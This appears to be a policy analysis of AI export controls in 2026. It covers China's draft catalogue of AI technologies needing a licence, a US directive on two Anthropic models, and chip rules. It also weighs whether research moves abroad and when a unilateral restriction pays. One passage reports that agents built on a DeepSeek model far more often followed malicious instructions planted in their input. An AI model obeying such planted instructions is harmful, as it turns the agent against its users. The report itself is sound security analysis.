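Companies seem to have won some changes. Two Beijing lawyers who took part in the discussions said the October draft reflected many of the companies' concerns, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. The account has an interest in making the process look consultative, but the treatment of chips supports the lawyers' claim. Officials had considered banning the manufacture of Chinese-designed chips abroad, but by October they were proposing near-automatic approval for it. Chinese chip designers needed this approval because China's own factories are years behind TSMC.

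### What the draft prohibits and what needs a licence

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China bans exports of the technologies in the first part of the catalogue and restricts exports of those in the second, longer part, which in practice means exporters need a licence. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said 14 of the proposed additions would go in the first part and 26 in the second (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

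The technical thresholds are in an annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through item by item. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives more detail on agents. The main AI entries are these:

| Technology | When the control applies | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Any size | Prohibited |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | No figure reported | Prohibited |
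| High-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | At the performance level set for agents | Prohibited |
| Models trained on China's "important data" and then offered as a service | Any size | Licence |
| Core technology of large models | At least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking | Licence |
| Agents | For example, splitting a task into 20 or more steps, running 60 agents together or choosing among 200 tools, with set accuracy rates | Licence |
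| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | No figure reported | Licence |
| AI chip design | 14 nanometres or below | Licence |
| Computing clusters | More than 10,000 AI chips | Licence |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories in China's data security law. Core data is more sensitive and covers matters such as national security and the foundations of the economy.

A large model needs to meet only one of the draft's three thresholds. The compute and parameter thresholds are fixed numbers, which more and more models will pass. The top-ten threshold depends on a model's rank at the time of export, so it rises as models improve. The draft does not name the rankings that count, though Reuters reported that they could concern performance, use or efficiency, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). If a ranking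 by use such as OpenRouter's counts, at least six Chinese models would have met the threshold in late November.

The ministry has not said which models the list would cover. By 荣's reading, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft excludes technology that is already public, including the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The list would therefore matter most for ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has not published.

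A new open-weight release would need a licence if the model met a threshold, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically, almost as soon as the developer files. Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad or do joint research with foreign resources would get the same treatment. Beijing's October 2025 rule on rare-earth technology was much stricter, and anyone who published controlled technology without permission faced punishment (商务部, 2025). Officials could therefore have used that rule as a model for controlling open AI releases, but chose not to.

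Even if a licence is granted automatically, the government now learns of each release in advance, and it could make approval slower or conditional without writing a new law.

The spokesperson said the controls do not cover foreigners' use of the restricted models through APIs, apps, websites and software services, or small versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but approval would be automatic if the Chinese company owned the cloud. A person who spoke to Reuters said researchers at large Chinese laboratories were asking whether the rules also covered training or running models on servers owned by foreign companies.

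One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign party take control of it. The requirement also covers exports already under way. Registration is not a licence, and the first companies completed it quickly. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models and license them abroad. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October.

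The ministries had published no final catalogue by 28 October and took comments until 15 November. Their previous revision took over six months, from a draft in January 2025 to a final version in July. At that pace the new catalogue would take effect in spring 2027, so in December 2026 companies most likely still had to register but did not yet need the new licences.

### Opposite ends of the same technology

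The US directive and the Chinese draft both limit exports of frontier AI, but they cover almost opposite things.

| | US directive of 12 June | Chinese draft of 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Two named models from one company | Technologies that meet set criteria, from any company |
| Use over the internet | Needed a licence | Outside the controls |
| Basis | The user's nationality | The movement of technology out of China |
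| Foreign staff at home | Cut off | Not named as a category |
| Warning | A few hours | A month of public comment, though registration began at once |

The United States withheld an AI service because it feared what users might do with it. China proposes to keep the means of building such services but still sell access to them. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing seems to prefer keeping research and intellectual property at home while selling access abroad.

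This largely explains why China would restrict access when it could gain by selling. Under the draft, a company in Paris that lost Fable 5 could still buy access to any Chinese model over the internet, so Chinese developers could keep filling such gaps. Like the narrow limit in the example, the draft would lose China few customers. It could still lose some, because a bank or ministry that wants an unpublished Chinese model on its own servers would have to wait for a licence and might buy something else.

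### Did the US directive cause the Chinese draft?

Chinese officials knew about the directive. The Shenzhen government trade office 深圳市商务发展促进中心 listed it on 22 June in its weekly bulletin, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). But according to 玉渊谭天, officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, and only eighteen days of that half were left when the directive took effect. The draft also covers solar cells and gene therapy, and a directive about two American models seems unlikely to have prompted those controls.

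The later dates fit even less well. Washington lifted its order on 30 June, before anyone reported the Chinese consultations. If the order had given China more to gain from restricting, lifting it should have reduced that gain, and Beijing should have lost interest. Beijing may have expected more such orders, since the US government had kept the right to reimpose this one. Or it may have been reacting to the older US chip controls.

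Retaliation is a poor explanation for the draft's content. A government that wanted to hurt American companies would be unlikely to let them keep using its country's best models online. Beijing had retaliated openly that June, when it put ten US entities on a restricted list and took procurement measures against 46 US companies. The commerce ministry told reporters that this was a response to a US list of "Chinese military companies" (MOFCOM, 2026). But the ministry named no provocation for the October draft and described the revision as routine work not aimed at any country.

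Those last words are weak evidence by themselves. The ministry used similar language in July 2023, when it introduced export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024, one day after Washington widened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States. It could act within a day because it had already built the licensing system. Beijing could later use the AI catalogue in the same way, so the catalogue has some bargaining value even if Beijing did not write it to retaliate.

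Fear of misuse would explain some entries well. The entries on malicious code and software vulnerabilities cover the same abilities that prompted the US directive, and the ministry warned that malicious groups might use such technology against critical infrastructure. However, a hacker abroad can also misuse a powerful general model through an API, and the draft does not restrict that access. A government worried mainly about misuse would have restricted access to such models first, as the United States did.

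The wording is better explained by precedent. The ministry justified the controls by pointing out that every major economy already had some and that China was following international practice. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also matches the one in the Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025, though that number was common by then and appeared in an earlier US executive order and a Californian law. The precedent was also older than the June directive. When 玉渊谭天 contrasted the draft with American practice, it named the diffusion rule but did not mention the directive.

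A wish to keep valuable technology in China fits the draft best. It explains why online access is exempt, registration covers sales of ownership and control, and solar power is on the list. Officials also had a recent example in Manus, an AI start-up whose sale to Meta they blocked in April 2026. In July 2025 they had added battery technologies to the catalogue, which CSET takes as a sign of confidence that China led the world in them. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, Chinese analysts likewise said the revision came about because China now exports technology as well as importing it. This explanation is weaker for AI chips, where China still trails.

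The June directive therefore probably had little effect on China's decision to write these controls. The years of US chip controls are more likely to have influenced it, both by setting a precedent and by making Chinese technology scarcer and more valuable to Beijing. If so, one country's restrictions do encourage the other's, but slowly and rather weakly. The evidence is stronger that China would have restricted some AI technology anyway and took care not to lose customers by doing so.

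### Limits on Chinese models in the United States

American officials and legislators have responded to the spread of Chinese models partly by trying to keep them out of the United States. Their proposals differ greatly in scope.

The narrowest restrictions cover only the government's own use. By early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had barred DeepSeek from state devices, and in December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove it. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would extend such a ban to all federal agencies and to AI from four countries, including China. The security case for these restrictions is fairly strong. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were about twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their input as agents built on American frontier models.

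In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would ban all imports of AI technology developed in China. Start-ups objected to the limits on Chinese open-weight models that Washington was reportedly considering in July 2026.

The two-supplier example shows why start-ups objected. Suppose the market is now the leader's home country. If the government bans the rival's free model, the leader raises its price from 1.5 to 5 and still serves half the market. Its profit rises by 1.75, from 0.75 to 2.5, but users lose 2.625, so the country as a whole is worse off by 0.875. A third of the users' loss falls on those who used the free model and now go without a model.

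If a free domestic model of quality 5 exists, the leader can charge only 2.5 after the ban. Its profit then rises by 0.5 and users lose 0.75, for a net loss of 0.25. American open-weight models from Nvidia and others would therefore make the net loss from a ban much smaller. Competition between American developers, which the example leaves out, would also hold prices down.

An American ban on Chinese models would be hard to enforce, because companies already have copies and an American company may not know that its supplier's model is adapted from a Chinese one. A ban also wouldn't win back customers abroad, where Chinese models are displacing American ones. It could even encourage Beijing to stop open releases, since Beijing would give up less by doing so once Chinese developers had lost their American users.

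### Countries that relied on open weights

Countries with no frontier developer lose the most if both producer states restrict. Suppose users in a third country can use either model from the two-supplier example or fall back on an old free copy of quality 4.

| Which states restrict | Users' total benefit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.875 | 0 |
| Only the leader's | 3.5 | 0.375 |
| Only the free rival's | 2.75 | 1.125 |
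| Both | 2 | 1.875 |

Losing the free model does three times as much damage as losing the better one, because half the users depended on it and it kept the leader's price down for everyone else. When both states restrict, the loss is 1.875, which is more than the two separate losses combined, because users who lose one supplier can no longer switch to the other.

China's draft falls far short of a full ban. Models already published would stay available, and new ones would still come out if the ministry grants licences automatically, as it has promised.

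However, the draft restricts online access to new Chinese models less than any other way of using them, but online access is also the easiest to cut off. If Chinese developers begin to keep their best models closed, as Baidu did with ERNIE 5.0, a foreign government that chose Chinese open weights for their security could use the new models only through an API. It would then depend on Beijing just as Anthropic's foreign customers depended on Washington in June.

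Chinese developers may also lack the computing power to serve everyone online. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because of a chip shortage, according to 虎嗅网's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026). The article estimates that Chinese companies could remotely use the equivalent of about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips abroad, three-quarters of them in South-East Asia. The US rule of 19 November threatens much of that supply because its licence requirement starts at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The rule's grace period lasts until about February 2027. Moonshot has reportedly given up a lease in Indonesia worth $150 million.

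The two states' rules can therefore both affect a third country, even where each leaves an exemption. A Chinese company serving Indonesian customers from its own cloud in Jakarta would get automatic approval from Beijing but could still need Washington's permission for the chips. An Indonesian company running a Chinese model's published weights itself would need neither, but it might be unable to sell the resulting product to an American agency that bans Chinese models.

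Beijing also promises easier terms for technology exports that support cooperation among members of WAICO, its new international AI organisation. This preference sorts countries into camps to some extent, although 玉渊谭天 presents the Chinese rules as free of that American habit. Washington plans to exclude WAICO members from its own coalition, so a country that joins WAICO to secure its supply of Chinese models may find American technology harder to get.

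## Does research move abroad?

In the 1990s, some American encryption companies avoided US export rules by developing software abroad. An AI developer that expects more orders like the one of 12 June 2026 could similarly try to move its headquarters abroad, open a research site in another country or train its models in foreign data centres. Its researchers could also leave on their own to work for foreign employers.

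### What a laboratory gains and loses by moving

Moving abroad benefits a laboratory if escaping the restriction is worth more than what the laboratory gives up. It may have fewer experienced researchers to hire, less computing power, and more difficulty reaching investors and customers. It also has to pay for the move.

Suppose a year under a restriction costs a laboratory 100 (all numbers are invented). Working elsewhere costs an extra 20 a year, and the move itself costs 100 once, which is equivalent to 10 a year at a discount rate of 10%. Moving therefore costs 30 a year. It is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a restriction is above 30% when moving avoids all the harm, or above 60% when it avoids only half.

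The laboratory could instead open a foreign site for a tenth of its staff. The site would cost 5 to set up and 1 a year in lost efficiency, and save at most 10 in a year with restrictions.

| Share of the harm that a move escapes | Whole laboratory moves if the yearly chance is above | New site pays if the yearly chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 15% |
| Half | 60% | 30% |
| A fifth | never | 75% |
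| None | never | never |

These figures are for restrictions that last a whole year. With an eighteen-day order every year, the laboratory would lose only about 5 a year, much less than the 20 it would lose by working elsewhere.

Most of the 20 comes from being near other people in the same field. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) measured this advantage by following 109,846 inventors in the United States. When inventors moved to a city with many others in their field, they produced noticeably more patents, and better ones. Moretti followed the same people over time, so the result does not simply reflect better inventors living in larger clusters. The ten largest computer science clusters had 69% of American inventors in that field, and the ten largest semiconductor clusters had 77%.

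The study covers individuals who moved between American cities, so it is only a rough guide to moving a laboratory abroad. A laboratory that moved as a whole would keep its teams together but lose its neighbours.

How much a laboratory loses by moving also depends on whether nearby laboratories move too. If they moved to the same place, its yearly loss might fall from 20 to 5, and moving would then be worthwhile at any risk above 15%. At a risk of 20%, no laboratory would move alone, although all of them would gain by moving together. This makes a cluster hard to break up, even when many of its members are unhappy with their government.

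### Rules that follow the laboratory

Moving research abroad may not avoid a US export control, and under Lutnick's order a foreign research site was worse off than headquarters. An American engineer could use Mythos 5 in San Francisco, but Anthropic needed a licence to provide it to an office in London.

Export controls can still apply to a laboratory's technology if the laboratory moves abroad. A model trained in California remains American technology, so sending its weights to a new headquarters abroad would be an export. The new parent company would be a foreign person, so the American subsidiary could need a licence to share a controlled model with it. The laboratory could avoid these restrictions by starting again abroad with new code, unless Washington extended its rules to foreign products made with American technology.

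Controls can also restrict the work people do abroad. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to support certain advanced chipmaking in China, even if they live there and work only with foreign technology. The US government could write a similar rule for AI.

Finally, US chip controls apply abroad. A laboratory overseas would almost certainly want Nvidia's chips, which need a US licence in many countries. Since November 2026, the US has also restricted who may use some of these chips in overseas data centres.

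| What moves | What it might escape | What would still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Some US company law and political pressure | Controls on American technology, citizens and chips |
| A new research site | Limits on US work visas | Export licences for models sent from home |
| Researchers who change employer | Limits on foreigners' access to American models | A ban on taking controlled technology with them |
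| Training runs | Local shortages of power or, for Chinese companies, of chips | Controls on chips, code and weights |

Foreign researchers, whom the June order singled out, can escape US restrictions most completely by moving abroad. A German engineer who leaves California to join Mistral in Paris no longer needs access to an American laboratory's models. The engineer is also not subject to US controls on citizens and permanent residents, which would still apply to an American colleague who made the same move.

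Training runs are the easiest part of research to move, because a company can rent computers abroad without relocating anyone. Chinese developers already do this on a large scale in South-East Asia to get chips they cannot buy at home. An American developer that did the same would still be subject to its own government, which licenses the same chips abroad.

### What companies did when visas ran short

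A limit on work visas, unlike an export control, applies only inside the country that sets it. A company that cannot bring an engineer to Seattle can usually hire the same person in Vancouver. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, tested whether American multinationals do this. The study focuses on the H-1B visa, which lets a company employ a foreign graduate for three years and renew once.

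For 2004, the yearly cap on new H-1B visas for companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Glennon compared companies that had relied heavily on these visas with those that had not. After the cut, the heavy users increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than the others. They were also 6% more likely to begin research and development in a new country. Before 2004, foreign employment had grown no faster at the heavy users than at the others, so the gap did not continue an earlier trend.

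Two visa lotteries provide a cleaner test. In 2007 and 2008, companies applied for so many visas within days that the government chose applications at random. Losing visas equal to 1% of a company's American staff raised the growth of its foreign employment by 12 to 16%. Glennon calculates that companies created about 0.3 jobs at foreign affiliates for each visa they failed to get.

The true figure is probably higher because the estimate covers only existing affiliates. It leaves out affiliates that companies opened in new countries, start-ups that planned to hire abroad from the beginning, and foreign multinationals that kept workers at home.

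Only the heaviest users, those whose visa applications equalled at least 1.6% of their American workforce, responded clearly. The response was also stronger at companies that did a lot of research. AI laboratories fit both descriptions fairly well. Much of the growth was in India and China, where many visa holders come from, and in Canada, which admits skilled immigrants more easily and is close to American headquarters.

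This is good evidence that companies enlarge foreign sites when they can't bring people in. It is weak evidence on whether companies leave, because Glennon studied only American multinationals and their affiliates. It is also a poor guide to the effects of an export control, because an engineer in Vancouver doesn't need an American visa but would still have needed a licence to use Mythos 5 in June.

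### Stem-cell research after 2001

In August 2001, the Bush administration stopped federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells extracted after that date. It continued to fund some work on existing cells. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counts later citations to the field's main papers from before the decision. It compares them with citations to early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. That field was also new, but the decision did not affect it.

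American research on embryonic stem cells fell 35–40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they could find other funding. Output also fell less for teams with foreign partners than for all-American teams.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant loss over the whole decade. They counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells and compared the countries where those researchers worked with the countries where researchers in two related fields worked.

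| Where the researchers worked | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with strict rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Researchers worldwide published only 42 papers on embryonic stem cells in the five years after the first major study in 1998, so even a large shortfall in those years barely affects the decade's total.

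Some of the work moved, but often within the United States. State governments provided $250 million for the research in 2007. Publications grew quickly in states that funded it early and fell in states that never did. California accounted for 30% of publications and Massachusetts for 12%. American scientists also worked more with colleagues abroad, who co-authored almost 30% of their papers. They chose partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as partners in countries with strict ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields.

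American scientists had lost only one source of money, so they could stay in the country and replace it with another. The countries with strict rules are a closer parallel to an export control, since they typically made the research illegal. Their share of the field was less than half their share of the two related fields. Some of that gap probably reflects public opinion rather than the law, because Vakili and colleagues also counted countries as strict if social norms discouraged the research.

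Foreign partnerships would also be harder for an AI laboratory. A stem-cell researcher in Boston could legally work with a team in Toronto, but an AI laboratory would need a licence to share a controlled model with a team there.

The funding limits also encouraged competitors. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews with people in the field in China, India and Brazil, who said American reluctance gave them a real chance to make a difference. Research can therefore grow abroad even if no American scientist or laboratory moves.

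### Foreign staff at American laboratories

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's foreign employees regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, but not to Fable 5 until the letter of 30 June, which explicitly covered releases to foreigners inside the United States.

It is unclear how many people the order affected. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a ban shuts most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. But the order did not cover foreign-born people who had become citizens or permanent residents, so 70% is much too high an estimate of the share affected. Several of Anthropic's best-known staff were born abroad, including co-founder Chris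 Olah, but Dey, Dastin and Thomas of Reuters could not determine their citizenship.

The harm could have spread well beyond Anthropic. Before June, officials had suggested barring foreign employees at all American laboratories from frontier models, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). The industry objected, and the administration left the idea out of its executive order of 2 June, but the directive ten days later revived fears of such a ban.

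Just Security recommends technology control plans, which chip and aerospace companies have used for decades. Such a plan sets out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. A laboratory could check most employees only against immigration records and government lists. It could also examine the foreign contacts of those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, and apply the strictest vetting to the few who could copy the weights. The president's memorandum of 5 June also offered government help with vetting.

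A plan like this would keep many foreign researchers at work, but Chinese citizens would have no exception comparable to the licence exceptions that cover some citizens of partner countries. If a Chinese researcher's job involved controlled technology, the laboratory would have to apply for a licence for that person and keep them away from the work while it waited. The government's policy is to refuse such licences for some weapons-related technology.

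In the location example, a Chinese researcher is therefore more likely to be excluded than a German one and has more reason to leave. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. China also recruits these researchers through state programmes such as Qiming.

A researcher who returns to China takes years of experience to a rival laboratory, and access controls cannot prevent this. Denying that person access to a model is worthwhile only if the security gained outweighs this loss. Granting the researcher permanent residence would remove the export problem.

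### Researchers who never arrive

A restriction can leave a country with fewer foreign researchers than it would otherwise have, even if none of them leaves. To use invented numbers again, suppose working in the United States is worth 20 a year more to researchers than working elsewhere, and moving in either direction is as bad for them as losing 10 a year. A researcher already in the country leaves only if the expected harm from restrictions is above 30 a year, and one who still lives abroad comes only if it is below 10. If the expected harm is 20, the researchers already there stay, but no new ones come.

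A drop in the number of researchers moving to a country is slow to show up in counts of those already there. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that, in July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Suppose a tenth of them leave or retire each year and an equal number arrive. If arrivals then halve, the group is only 5% smaller after one year and about a fifth smaller after five.

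Coming to the United States was getting harder before the directive. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski et al., 2025) warned that longer immigration waits and foreign competition threatened recruitment. It also noted that immigrants had founded two-thirds of the top American AI start-ups, so fewer arrivals could mean fewer new companies later. In September 2025, the government put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for workers abroad.

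Any fall in arrivals during 2026 therefore has several likely causes, and an eighteen-day order is probably not the main one. Researchers could look for the order's effect by comparing how often foreign and American candidates turned down job offers from the same laboratory before and after June. The laboratories have these records but do not publish them.

### Offices and offers since June 2026

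American laboratories have expanded abroad since the directive, but they were already doing so before it. On 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter, *US AI giants are flocking to London* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were taking record amounts of office space in the city.

In October, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government on AI safety and testing models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). The company did not disclose how many people would work there. It may have opened the office for ordinary reasons, such as selling to Asian customers and staying on good terms with a government. Without figures for research staff, the opening is weak evidence that research is moving abroad, especially since the company remains in San Francisco.

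Reports that Anthropic urged other firms to leave the United States remain unconfirmed. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and promised to comply. It also supported a legal process that would let the government block unsafe releases. Others did urge AI firms to leave, including The Garrison Center in its opinion piece *If the US Government Won’t Respect Freedom of Speech*.

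The most public invitation came from Austrian politicians, who wrote to the EU about offering Anthropic a "new home". The Norwegian report *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen* (Knudsen, 2026) questioned how realistic this was. Europe could offer political support and, eventually, data centres, but it would struggle to provide the neighbours that make San Francisco valuable. Washington could also control the export of every model Anthropic had already trained.

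Governments can more easily attract individuals, who need only a visa and a job. In July 2023, Canada offered work permits to 10,000 people with H-1B visas, and applicants filled all the places within two days. Not all of them necessarily moved, and some may only have wanted a fallback. The EU set aside €500 million in 2025 to attract scientists from abroad. The same year, China introduced a visa for young science and technology graduates that does not require a job offer.

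All these offers came before the directive. The European Future AI Initiative's planned laboratory could make a stronger offer, because researchers would have something to join. Computing power may matter more than the visa to someone deciding whether to leave San Francisco, since a frontier researcher cannot do the same work without enough chips.

### Manus and the way out of China

Chinese founders have had stronger reasons to leave than American ones, because both governments' rules make it harder to run an international AI company from China. Since January 2025, the United States has restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies. Chinese companies also have trouble buying the best chips, and Anthropic does not offer its models in China. A founder who moves to Singapore can reduce all these problems while staying fairly close to Chinese engineers.

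Manus shows how far such a move can go. The start-up became famous in March 2025 for an AI agent built partly on Anthropic's models. It then raised money from the American investor Benchmark, moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

By then Manus had moved its headquarters and its core engineers. Beijing still had power over it, because the founders were Chinese citizens and had developed the product in China. In January 2026, the commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and foreign investment. The authorities reportedly stopped two founders from leaving the country during the review, and in April they blocked the sale.

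Manus had paid to move but escaped only part of China's rules. China claims authority over technology developed there, much as the United States does over American technology. The important difference is that China can stop people from travelling, whereas foreign engineers at an American laboratory are free to resign and fly home.

Beijing had begun to limit the movement of AI researchers before the Manus case. In early 2025 it reportedly advised leading researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. Such limits keep knowledge in the country, but they also make it harder for researchers to learn from foreign colleagues. They may also discourage talented students abroad from returning, because they might not be allowed to leave again.

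In the consultations of summer 2026, officials discussed limiting which investors could fund Chinese AI companies, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. They also considered treating the leak or theft of proprietary AI as a national-security crime. They had not decided on either. But under the registration rule in force since October, a company in Manus's position might now have to tell the government before agreeing to a sale.

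These rules make it much less attractive to move late, but they may encourage founders to move early. A founder who leaves China after building a successful product risks losing a sale of the company, as Manus did, while one who sets up in Singapore before writing any code has less Chinese technology for Beijing to claim. If limits on foreign investors also make money scarcer at home, more founders may choose to start abroad. They would give up easy access to Chinese engineers and could still face travel limits whenever they went home.

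## When does a unilateral restriction still achieve its purpose?

A restriction can be worth imposing even if it sends customers to foreign suppliers, pushes the target to build a replacement and deters foreign researchers. Its main purpose is usually to keep a dangerous capability from an adversary, so a government has to weigh those losses against how long the restriction delays that adversary.

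### The case for restricting

A government that is unsure how dangerous a model is can restrict it now and lift the restriction later, but it cannot take back a capability that has spread.

Even a short delay helps if defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that banks and power companies run. Defenders need time because they have to find and fix as many flaws as possible, when an attacker needs only one, and installing fixes on thousands of old machines takes months. If trusted defenders have the model three months before everyone else, they can fix many of the flaws before attackers start looking. Anthropic was already giving selected partners this kind of head start with Mythos 5.

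Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the June order, concede that a model of that class could give a hostile actor a real advantage against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its safeguards failed.

A restriction can also work even if foreign models are good. In the Council on Foreign Relations newsletter *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman describes the alternatives open to foreign users as a step behind the best American models. An office worker may hardly notice the difference, but it might matter to an attacker, since even Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models in the simulated network attack.

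Acting alone is also faster. The Netherlands and Japan took nine months or more to join the October 2022 chip controls. A government that insists on a joint restriction has to leave the product on sale until its slowest partner agrees.

### Weighing delay against cost

A simple condition puts the gains and losses together. A restriction pays if

vD > cM + vA.

D is how many months the restriction delays the target, and v is the security value of each month of delay. M is how many months the restriction lasts, and c is the monthly loss of sales and allied trust. A is how many months the restriction brings forward rivals' own work, for example by giving them customers or a reason to build.

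Suppose a restriction delays its target by six months and each month of delay is worth 10, so the delay is worth 60 (all the numbers here are invented). Lost sales and trust come to 3 a month for six months, or 18 in total. Each month that rivals gain adds another 10 to the losses. If they gain two months, the losses total 38 and the restriction is still worthwhile. A gain of five months raises the total to 68, which is more than the delay is worth. The break-even point is a gain of 4.2 months.

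Some of these terms are much easier to measure than others. M is easy to count afterwards but can't be known at the start unless the order has an end date, and Lutnick's letter had none. Lost sales appear in billing records, while a loss of trust shows up only later, when foreign customers choose their next supplier.

Estimating D requires guessing what the target would have done without the restriction, and the target's past release dates give a rough baseline. A is harder to estimate. The study of the 2007 US rule on military end uses found that Chinese companies applied for more patents after losing American suppliers, but an increase in patent applications can't be converted into months.

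Nobody can measure v, because it depends on a judgement about attacks that may never happen. Officials can instead work out how large v must be for the restriction to be worthwhile. In the example, if rivals gain two months, v must be above 4.5. Officials then need to argue only that a month of delay is worth more than one and a half times the loss from a month of restriction, which is easier than defending an exact value.

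The condition also assumes that every month a rival gains does the same harm, v. That is reasonable if the rival is the adversary, but Washington loses far less if Mistral, a French laboratory, catches up a little sooner. If each month does 2 units of harm instead of 10, a five-month gain does 10 units of harm instead of 50, and the restriction that failed the condition before now meets it easily.

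The other assumption is that a restriction stops doing harm when it ends. Under that assumption, an eighteen-day order (about 0.6 months) that delays an adversary for as long as it lasts produces 6 units of benefit and 1.8 of harm. But suppose the model's overnight disappearance also does 15 units of harm by reducing trust, however soon the model returns. The order would then have to delay the adversary by about 1.7 months, nearly three times as long as it lasted, for the benefit to match the harm.

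### How a chip shortage limits rivals

Displacement and substitution may stay limited mainly because both require advanced chips. A conventional software company can serve another million customers by letting them download a copy, but an AI developer that serves customers online needs additional chips to do so, and it needs the same kind of chips to train its next model.

Suppose a rival serves half of a market and has enough chips for 60% of it. If the leader withdraws, the rival can take on only another 10% of the market, even if all the leader's customers want to switch. The rest have to wait, pay more or use an older model.

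Serving new customers can also slow the rival's research. If training a new model takes the rival six months with 60 units of computing power, moving 20 of those units to customers stretches the training to nine months. The extra revenue can offset this delay only if the rival can buy or rent more chips.

Moonshot ran short of computing power within days of releasing Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that requests far exceeded the company's forecasts over 48 hours, and that on 19 July it stopped accepting new consumer subscribers and reserved all its available computing power for existing ones. Fable 5 was back on sale by then, so the US order had stranded few of these people. A ban that lasted into July would have sent more customers to a company that already had no computing power to spare. Later that month, Moonshot was looking for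 more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a much larger model, Kimi K4, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

The chip shortage does little to limit how many people use existing Chinese models with open weights, because any cloud company with spare chips can host them, including companies in the United States. Chinese models handled more than half of OpenRouter's traffic in late November despite the shortage. The shortage has a greater effect on what Chinese developers earn from these models, and probably the greatest effect on training new ones, because developers have to find all the chips for that themselves.

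### The US rule of November 2026

The United States already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. But Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others. On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop what they were already doing.

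The rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres linked to work as a single system count together towards the threshold of about 750 H100s, so an operator cannot stay below it by splitting a customer's computing among them. An operator also needs a licence if it takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived.

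Officials will consider applications case by case. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule leaves out commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because Commerce considers them less of a threat.

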